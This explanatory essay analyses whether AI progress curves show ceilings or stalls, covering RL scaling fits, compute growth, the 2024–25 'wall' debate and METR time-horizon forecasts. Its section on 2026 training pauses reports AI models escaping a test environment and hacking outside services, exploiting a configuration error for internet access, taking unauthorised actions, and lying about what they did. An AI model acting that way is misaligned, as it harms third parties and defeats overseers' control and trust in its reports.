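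The choice of curve can affect the estimated ceiling as much as the choice of recipe. Fitting a power law instead of an S-curve to the data after 5,000 GPU-hours raises the estimate by 0.095, slightly more than the precision fix did. Comparing the ceilings of two recipes is therefore meaningful only if both come from the same kind of curve.

### S-shaped or logarithmic

A more basic disagreement is whether to fit a ceiling at all. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, point out that the plateau of the S-curve usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Several groups instead use a log-linear law,

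R(C) = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref),

in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. C_ref is a reference level of compute, and b sets the size of the gain. Meta, for example, reported log-linear gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

The log-linear law has no ceiling, so it can describe a pass rate only over a limited range, such as the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. For the standard version of ScaleRL, a line tangent to the curve at its midpoint would reach the ceiling at about 7,200 GPU-hours, when the S-curve itself would have made 88% of its gain. Someone whose training runs ended well before that point could fit either law and see little difference.

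Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on two runs that started from Qwen3-14B-Base. One run trained only on mathematics, and the other also included some programming problems. They fitted the laws to the first 200 training steps, where both had an average R² above 0.99, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The mixed run levelled off, and the S-curve better predicted its average score and its results on two mathematics tests and a planning test. The log-linear law increasingly overestimated those results.

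Neither law was better overall, and an excellent fit to the first 200 steps did not show which run's curve would later bend. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had tested their model on problems of the same kind as its training data, while Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks. Separate benchmarks are a harder test, but they are closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a model will keep improving.

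Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory that accounts for both laws. A model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the strategies that work. The gains grow at first, then shrink once almost all of the probability is on working strategies. Either formula approximates a limited stretch of this process well. They calculate that the error stays below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. The proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem and a fixed skill at carrying out each strategy once the process is under way. The theory explains how both laws can fit the same data, but it gives no way to predict the ceiling of a real run before the curve bends.

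### A ceiling that another recipe passed

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) refitted an S-curve without some of its data, much as Hsieh and colleagues had done for SARS. The curve came from a form of self-play in which one copy of a model invents problems and another learns by solving them. In principle nothing limits this process, because the problems can get harder as the solver improves, but earlier systems of this kind had plateaued.

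Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of a fixed set of 3,323 mathematical statements that the solver had proved at least once in Lean, the proof-checking language. They fitted the same S-curve as Khatri and colleagues, but used the number of generated attempts instead of GPU-hours. The fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when they randomly removed half of the points, and fell by 1.6% when they removed the last 30% of the data.

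The second check, removing the end of the curve, is more informative because it shows what the researchers would have concluded if they had stopped earlier. They would have put the ceiling slightly too low, which is the usual direction of error for early S-curve fits, but the shift was small compared with the errors in early epidemic forecasts. After random deletion, the remaining points still cover the whole curve, including its flattest part, so that check mainly measures the effect of noise. Neither check shows how much the ceiling would vary if the whole run were repeated, which Khatri and colleagues tested with three runs. Bailey and colleagues describe the true ceilings as unobservable and use the fitted ones only to supplement the results of long runs.

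Their new method adds a third copy of the model, the guide, which rates the invented problems for relevance and clarity. Without it, the copy that invents problems drifted towards long, convoluted statements that the solver could often prove but learned little from. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. That gap of 1.6 points, or 2.4% of the lower figure, is only slightly larger than the variation in either check, so the ceilings alone are modest evidence that the guide raises the limit.

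The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is much stronger because it does not depend on extrapolating the new method's curve. Ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the same model, never solved 1,346 of the statements, and its S-curve was levelling off. The new method solved almost 10% of those 1,346 statements. Its measured success rate passed the fitted ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds of training.

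That fitted ceiling may well have been accurate for the training recipe that produced it, even though a different recipe took the same model further. It was estimated with one family of curves and applied only to that recipe on one set of problems.

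## Stalls: slowdowns caused by inputs, obstacles or decisions

Over the years covered by a chart of AI progress, developers buy more chips each year, change their methods and sometimes pause training. Any of these can bend the curve. To tell their effects from a ceiling, an analyst has to split progress into the growth of the input and the gain per unit of input.

If a score S depends on training compute C, its rate of change over time is

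dS/dt = (dS/d log₁₀ C) × (d log₁₀ C/dt),

that is, the points gained per tenfold increase in compute, multiplied by the number of tenfold increases per year.

The model in the earlier example gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. If its developer uses ten times as much compute each year, the score rises by 10 points a year. If compute only doubles each year, which is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, the score rises by about 3 points a year. Progress is then about 70% slower, but on a chart of score against the logarithm of compute, the new points continue the same straight line.

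| Growth of compute per year | Points per tenfold increase | Points per year | Curve against log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 | 10 | straight |
| Twofold | 10 | 3 | straight |
| Tenfold | falls to 3 | 3 | bends |
| None | 10 | 0 | stops |

A score that rises by 3 points a year could therefore mean that the developer has slowed its purchases of compute or that it is getting less improvement from them. Outsiders often can't tell which, because leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use. In an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, whereas three years earlier well-known public trends had shown how loss improved over many orders of magnitude of compute. Khatri and colleagues have published a scaling law for their own reinforcement learning recipe, but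 not for the recipes behind commercial models.

Steady progress on a logarithmic curve requires the input to grow by the same factor each year. If compute instead grows by equal amounts, from 10 units to 20, 30 and 40, the yearly gains shrink from 3.0 points to 1.8 and then 1.2, so the chart flattens even though the developer spends more every year.

A freeze in spending need not stop progress either. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as Epoch AI estimates, the score rises by about 11 points a year. If budgets stop growing, but each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year and algorithms improve as before, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year and the score still rises by 6 points. That last estimate may be too optimistic, since researchers may need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms.

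### What can run short

Training budgets can grow tenfold a year for only a few years before money runs short. At that rate, a budget of $1 billion would reach $100 trillion after five years, close to the yearly output of the world economy. Slower growth can last longer. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, cites a Morgan Stanley projection that $2.9 trillion will be spent on building AI data centres by 2028. He also quotes the analyst Benedict Evans, who calls current spending a lot of money but "not an impossible amount", and compares it with the roughly $600 billion that oil and gas companies spend every year.

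Investment also depends on progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told The Guardian that many of the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. If progress fell short of that, they might invest less, compute would grow more slowly, and progress would slow further. A modest slowdown could therefore become a stall even if the return on compute had not changed.

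Power shortages and public opposition can also limit compute. Constantin (2026) writes in the *Stanford AI100 report* that data centres and chip production are straining energy and freshwater supplies, and that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November 2026. Such votes reduce the supply of compute regardless of how much another data centre would improve a model's score.

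A shortage of data is harder to recognise because it reduces the gain from compute instead of slowing the growth of compute. When a model keeps growing but its training text doesn't, its loss levels off above the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The curve bends even when plotted against compute, so separating the growth of the input from the return on it suggests levelling off. That is correct for model size, but more text would restart the improvement, so a developer who could find it would call the same curve a stall. Separating input from return works only if the analyst has included every input that matters.

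### Training pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately stopped parts of their training. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response as a temporary slowdown in "the pace of scaling". For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

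Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning over the summer after its Claude models took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

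OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI judged that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A chart of public releases has a gap where GPT-6.1 would have been, even though OpenAI had trained it.

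In the most recent delay, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January 2027, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to work such as alignment.

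These stops are too short to show up on most charts. If a score normally rises by 10 points a year, a complete halt of 11 days leaves it about 0.3 points lower than it would otherwise be, a halt of two weeks 0.4 points and a halt of six weeks 1.2. On a benchmark with an error of a point or two, nobody would notice the difference. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial in a race". He was comparing it with one US company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months.

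The effect of a pause on the later curve depends on what happens to the inputs in the meantime. If everything stops and later resumes at the same pace, the curve moves to the right by the length of the pause and keeps its slope. But if chips continue to arrive while training is on hold, the developer can restart with more compute and may catch up with the old trend. Safety measures can also have a lasting effect, because they use compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If a developer with a fixed supply of compute needed that much extra for all its training, it would have 17% less left for the training itself. In the running example, this would cause a one-time loss of 0.8 points, after which the developer's score would rise as fast as before.

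Anthropic has also introduced a delay aimed at the speed of research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before the company may use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or one every month or two. Two weeks is a sizeable part of that interval, though researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

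The dates of those three models also show that Anthropic's partial pause in the summer did not stop its model development. UNN reports that the company has recently withheld new frontier models from public release. A chart of public models could therefore flatten while the company's internal models keep improving.

### When a new method takes over

Progress can also slow because a method reaches its ceiling, even if money, chips and data are plentiful. Growth restarts if researchers then find another method with a higher ceiling. Suppose successive methods have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each takes five years to go from the previous ceiling to its own. The best result then grows tenfold every five years. On a logarithmic axis it looks like a staircase around a straight line, and an S-curve with a plateau at the end fits any single step well.

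This stepwise growth continues only as long as new methods arrive. If the next one takes ten years instead of five, the average growth rate over that step halves, and if none arrives, performance stays at the last plateau. A chart of records can also leave out a new method in its early years, when it may perform worse than the mature one it will replace, so it helps to plot each method separately.

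The record for the fastest aircraft rose through three or four generations of technology and then stopped, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Each generation, beginning with propellers and turbojets, improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h. According to the essay, that record still stands because the economic and regulatory will to build anything faster was missing.

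That speed is a limit for one kind of engine rather than for flight. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew about twice as fast, though it doesn't count for the jet aircraft record. This makes the airspeed record a stall, since a better method existed and nobody paid to develop it into a successor. The record dates from 1976, so a stall can last half a century. Growth can resume only if somebody chooses to remove the cause.

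Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, is a different case. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, 760 times as fast. Two decades later the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, only 60% faster than the Pentium 4.

Heat caused the change. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. For decades, when engineers made transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction, they could also divide C and V by 1.4 and multiply f by 1.4. This halved the power per transistor, and twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stayed the same. Around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when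 switched off. If V is fixed, shrinking transistors and raising the frequency by the same factor as before leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

With ordinary cooling, clock speed levelled off near a physical limit. Enthusiasts have exceeded 8 gigahertz by cooling chips with liquid nitrogen or helium, which is impractical in a laptop. Meanwhile transistors kept shrinking, and engineers used the extra ones to build several processor cores into each chip. A Pentium 4 of 2004 had about 125 million transistors, whereas Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. The B200 is also much larger and more expensive, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. Computing still clearly kept improving after 2005, though less so for programs that could use only one core.

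### The "wall" claims of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that AI developers were disappointed with the gains from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A month later he compared training data to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

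By then developers were already putting more compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. OpenAI had introduced o1 in September 2024, two months before the reports. On the AIME mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model. In December, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Neither improvement required a much larger pre-training run. The reports may have been right about pre-training, but that is only one method of improving AI, so they didn't show that progress in the whole field was ending.

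The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived talk that AI progress had hit a wall. Landymore describes the launch as disappointing, with only marginal benchmark gains over the previous model. But OpenAI had released o3 only four months earlier, and steady progress at 10 points a year would add only about 3 points in that time. A comparison with GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have shown a much larger gain. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 was a poor test of whether more compute still helps.

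According to Landymore, Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pre-training and later training, and said he saw no walls. He had an interest in saying so, and Google did not publish the data needed to check it. Still, a large gain from pre-training a year after the first reports would be hard to explain if the method had reached its ceiling in 2024. Anthropic's recent delay is further evidence against a ceiling, because postponing pre-training would sacrifice nothing if pre-training had stopped helping.

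Since then, scores have risen quickly wherever tests left room for higher scores, as on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September 2026. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining development at Anthropic and, The Indian Express reports, estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The faster growth began only two months after the launch of GPT-5.

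METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. If so, the gain from each unit of compute must have risen, or some other input must have grown. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with research, which would make AI labour a separate input. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

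The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Part of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone can be read as a single jump, with the same rate before and after it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Still, none of these estimates supports the claim that progress hit a wall in 2025, because even the lowest describes growth at least as fast as before.

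### The case for a coming slowdown

Sceptics make a stronger case that AI progress will slow in the next few years than that it has slowed in the last two. In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). By Constantin's summary, the panel credits the main advances of the past five years to growth in compute and data, but concludes that good data which developers haven't already used are getting scarce, and that the computing power behind frontier models has become too expensive. It also sees no sign yet of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic figures or in what companies earn from it. If that continues, investors will have less reason to pay for more compute.

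AI results can keep accelerating until the year an input runs out. The AI100 panel's description of the supply of inputs is therefore compatible with another 2026 Stanford publication, the AI Index, which describes results. OODA Loop's summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report*, describes AI capability as "accelerating, not plateauing". The AI Index also relies on a weak example, a rise from 60% to nearly 100% on SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks should keep a model without leaked answers well below 100%.

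The AI100 panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This is in effect a forecast that new methods will take over, and the panel does not predict a ceiling. METR's researchers are more optimistic about the near future and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next year. But they studied only one company, and thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check it.

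Toby Ord doubts that inputs can keep growing exponentially and expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He bases the timing on the cost of reinforcement learning. When it made up 1% of a model's training cost, a developer could do ten times as much and pay only 9% more in total. Once it makes up half of the cost, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. On this view, the rapid gains from reasoning models came partly from a cheap increase in reinforcement learning that developers can't repeat. They could still avoid the slowdown if AI labour makes algorithms improve faster, as METR's findings suggest, or if another new method starts from a similarly small share of training cost.

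Ord's forecast will be hard to test on a chart, because a slowdown in 2027 could come from the rising cost of reinforcement learning, the data shortage that the AI100 panel describes, or pauses like Anthropic's.

### Signs of a ceiling and signs of a stall

If developers add a lot more input and the score hardly moves, the curve is probably levelling off. The increase has to be large, because doubling compute in the running example adds only 3 points, and noise can hide that. It also has to include the input that is limiting progress. A developer who enlarges a model without finding more text may see little improvement and wrongly blame the method. Faulty test questions can also hide a real gain.

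A ceiling is also more plausible when independent teams stop at the same level, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake or run out of money at the same time. But AI developers aren't very independent. They borrow each other's methods, train on much of the same web text and buy chips from a few suppliers, so one shortage could stop them all. They also test their models on the same benchmarks, and the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified would stop every team's models at a similar score.

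A known bound near the plateau, such as the top mark of a test or the heat limit of a chip, makes the case for levelling off much stronger. But the bound may apply only to the measure or the method. Heat limited clock speed without limiting computing as a whole, and 3,500 km/h was the limit for one type of engine, though rockets had already gone faster. A bound far above the current level can't explain a slowdown today.

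An abrupt break in the curve suggests a stall, because a process usually slows gradually as it approaches its ceiling, whereas a pause or a failed delivery of chips happens at a particular time. Charts of record scores often show false breaks because they stay flat between releases. Epoch AI has used a statistical test to look for real ones. Some stalls begin gradually. If compute grows tenfold in one year, then fivefold, threefold and twofold in the next three, the running example gains 10, 7, 4.8 and 3 points, which looks like a curve approaching a ceiling. Some ceilings also take effect suddenly, such as the top mark of a test whose questions are spread evenly by difficulty.

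A missing input can be a result of a stall as well as a cause. Developers who find that more compute no longer helps will stop increasing their spending on it, and a chart will then show flat scores next to flat spending. The best check is to restore the input and see whether growth resumes. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks later, but this is weak evidence about the pause because outsiders don't know how much of the model's training took place after the restart.

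If other measures are still rising, progress hasn't halted generally, so a shortage that affects everything can't explain the flat one. The flat measure could still have either stalled or reached a ceiling of its own, as clock speed did. The rising measures may also be the ones that are easiest to improve. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers. Work without clear answers could slow down while those scores keep rising.

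## The dispute over whether METR's time-horizon curve is bending

METR's time horizons suit an argument about ceilings better than most measures of AI, because they have no maximum score that would force the curve to flatten. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued, within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

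Their trend line comes from a linear regression of the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, h, on its release date, d:

ln h = β₀ + β₁d.

This implies exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2/β₁, so a doubling every seven months corresponds to a β₁ of about 0.1 per month.

METR reported an R² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. A recent bend would hardly lower that figure, so a high R² doesn't rule one out. Suppose a horizon doubles twelve times at regular intervals and then stops growing for two more intervals. A straight line through the logarithms of those 15 values still has an R² of 0.99, because the two flat points at the end have little effect compared with the earlier 4,096-fold rise.

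METR also compared the exponential with a linear and a hyperbolic curve, both of which fitted worse. In an appendix, it considered an S-curve and dismissed an early plateau because the fitted inflection point lay far in the future.

### An S-curve through the raw horizons

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania got a very different date. For *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, which they released in February 2026, they took METR's results for the 15 models it had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

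h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x).

Here γ is the ceiling. The estimated inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. On the paper's reading, the gains since o1-preview in September 2024 form the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

They aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it keeps the caveat and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

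The S-curve depends heavily on how the fit weights errors. METR minimised squared errors in ln h, while Ge and colleagues minimised them in h itself. Suppose a curve is 20% too high both for a model with a horizon of 4 minutes and for one with a horizon of 150 minutes. The two errors count equally in logarithms, but in minutes they are 0.8 and 30, so after squaring, the second counts about 1,400 times as much as the first.

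A fit to the raw values therefore follows the last handful of models, and five years of data that look exponential barely affect it. If the fit put GPT-3.5's horizon at one minute instead of 30 seconds, the total squared error would rise by only 0.25.

Neither raw horizons nor their logarithms are automatically the right values to fit, but the noise in METR's estimates is a reason to prefer logarithms. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When errors grow with the horizon, the longest horizons are the least certain, and a fit to raw values gives them the most weight.

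### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues don't rest their case on a single S-curve. They also propose a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b(d) is the ability of the best base model at date d, before any training in reasoning, and r(d) is the quality of its reasoning. The r term applies only to models trained to reason. The two terms are multiplied because reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is of little use to a weak one.

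With separate S-curves for the base model and reasoning, the base model's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, and reasoning's falls on 6 June 2026. In this account, larger training runs drove the early growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless somebody finds another improvement as large as reasoning. The paper doesn't predict whether anyone will, and leaves that question to people who know the field.

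They support the idea with a theorem about k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

Up to time 0, f(x) stays within a factor of five of a constant times e^(kx), which is exponential growth. Between the inflection points it roughly follows

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²),

and after the last one it stays between ¼ and 1.

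The proof relies on σ(x) being close to e^x well before its inflection point and close to 1 well after it. A technology that hasn't yet reached its inflection point adds about 1 to the growth rate of the product, and one that has passed it adds almost nothing. The rest of the proof uses geometric series to bound the errors in this approximation. With three technologies and α = 4, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14.

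So the theorem's growth rate falls from the start, and its curve bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic chart. METR's horizons, however, began to grow faster in 2024. The theorem doesn't match this because it assumes that all k technologies improve exponentially from the beginning, including those not yet invented. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data adds reasoning only when reasoning models appear, so its growth can speed up.

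The theorem's ceiling is also less surprising than it sounds, because each factor is below 1 and so the product must be too. If a finite number of technologies each level off, their combined effect will also level off, but a forecaster can't use the theorem to work out how many technologies there will be.

### Comparing the errors

Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of five curves. Its square root is a typical error in minutes.

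| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The single S-curve comes first partly because it is the only one fitted by minimising this error. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithms, and the three base-and-reasoning models were fitted to the probability of success on each task.

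The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than an exponential. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinite ceiling, so under the same fitting criterion the S-curve always fits the data at least as well, whether or not a ceiling exists. Testing whether the extra parameter captures something real requires data not used in the fit, and with 15 models there was little to set aside.

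The last row can't be strong evidence against exponential growth. When γ₂ is close to zero, that model reduces to a plain exponential, so one of its possible settings is METR's own curve, which has an error of about 340. The model's actual error is more than eight times as large, and the difference must come from the fitting method and the prior assumptions. Ge and colleagues say that comparing errors across these methods isn't fair, and they list the lack of out-of-sample tests as a key limitation.

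### Later models

New models soon provided such a test. The leading model on 6 June 2025 was o3, whose horizon Kwa and colleagues put at around 110 minutes. An inflection point on that date therefore implies a ceiling of about twice that length, close to four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, had a horizon of about five hours. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares the two in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, a forecast slightly above the long-run trend, but it had already reached half that by February. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

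Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, which is above the implied ceiling. Ge and colleagues' S-curve put the ceiling too low, which is the usual error of early logistic fits.

METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about seven and a half hours in July 2026, when the base-and-reasoning forecast was due to diverge from the exponential. METR's estimates had passed that level by February 2026.

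*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) complicates the comparison because it introduced a larger suite with more long tasks in January 2026. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results from the old suite for models from 2019 to November 2025. METR didn't re-estimate the models from before 2023 with the new suite, so nobody can compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period. A chart that adds Opus 4.6 and Mythos to Ge and colleagues' data joins two different series.

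Errors in the human times also matter, though they affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis including the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A 12-hour horizon divided by 2.3 is 5.2 hours, still above the implied ceiling.

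METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't rule this out. If it did, its human completion times for those tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones, and its horizons for recent models are too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the chart shows.

Ge and colleagues' remaining claim is the general one that growth could level off soon, with reasoning past its inflection point after June 2026. METR's November 2026 update found no sign of this on tasks that a program can check. The update's full title (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) also includes the words "getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the older suite's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*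 (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

METR also tested judgement in the same update, and the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are new and have no earlier scores for comparison, so the results don't yet show whether the models are improving at them, or how fast.

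Growth could also slow without any ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new suite that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Like Toby Ord, it forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, which it puts at 2026 or 2027.

### Four trajectories through the same results

A blog post on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, asks how much METR's newer results can show about the shape of the curve. The author used a model from educational testing, where the probability that an AI solves a task is

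p = σ(a(θ − b)).

θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random component, because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

The author then modeled ability over time in four ways. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, a quadratic accelerates, a power law may speed up or slow down, and an S-curve levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, differing by at most about six points on a score of how well each predicts results left out of the fit one at a time.

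| Path of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

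The ranges are 95% intervals, and the author connects the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures Project's forecast of fully automated programming. Each interval assumes that its own path is correct. None includes the possibility that the threshold is never reached, although the S-curve fits the past about as well as the other paths do. The author also says that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exactly known.

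Ge and colleagues' S-curve starts as an exponential and can only slow down from there. This one is an S-curve in ability, which can first bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, then straighten and level off, so it can fit a period in which growth speeds up. Growth did speed up in the fitted power law, which is some evidence against a slowdown within the data but doesn't show what happens afterwards.

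The data were no more informative about a vertical asymptote. When the author tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, the estimated date stayed close to the prior assumption.

A METR researcher replied that some of these shapes would fit results going back to 2019 badly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted all four to the combined data, and their scores were even closer together, within about three points. All of the smooth curves fit poorly around a kink in the trend, roughly where the newer data begin.

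### Testing curves on later models

Leaving out one result at a time is a mild test, because the remaining data still include results from the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) imitates real forecasting, where the models to be predicted have not been released. For METR's horizons, Epoch first fitted each of eight curves to the models released between 2023 and January 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted the horizons of later models. It then repeated the process, adding one model to the fit each time. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

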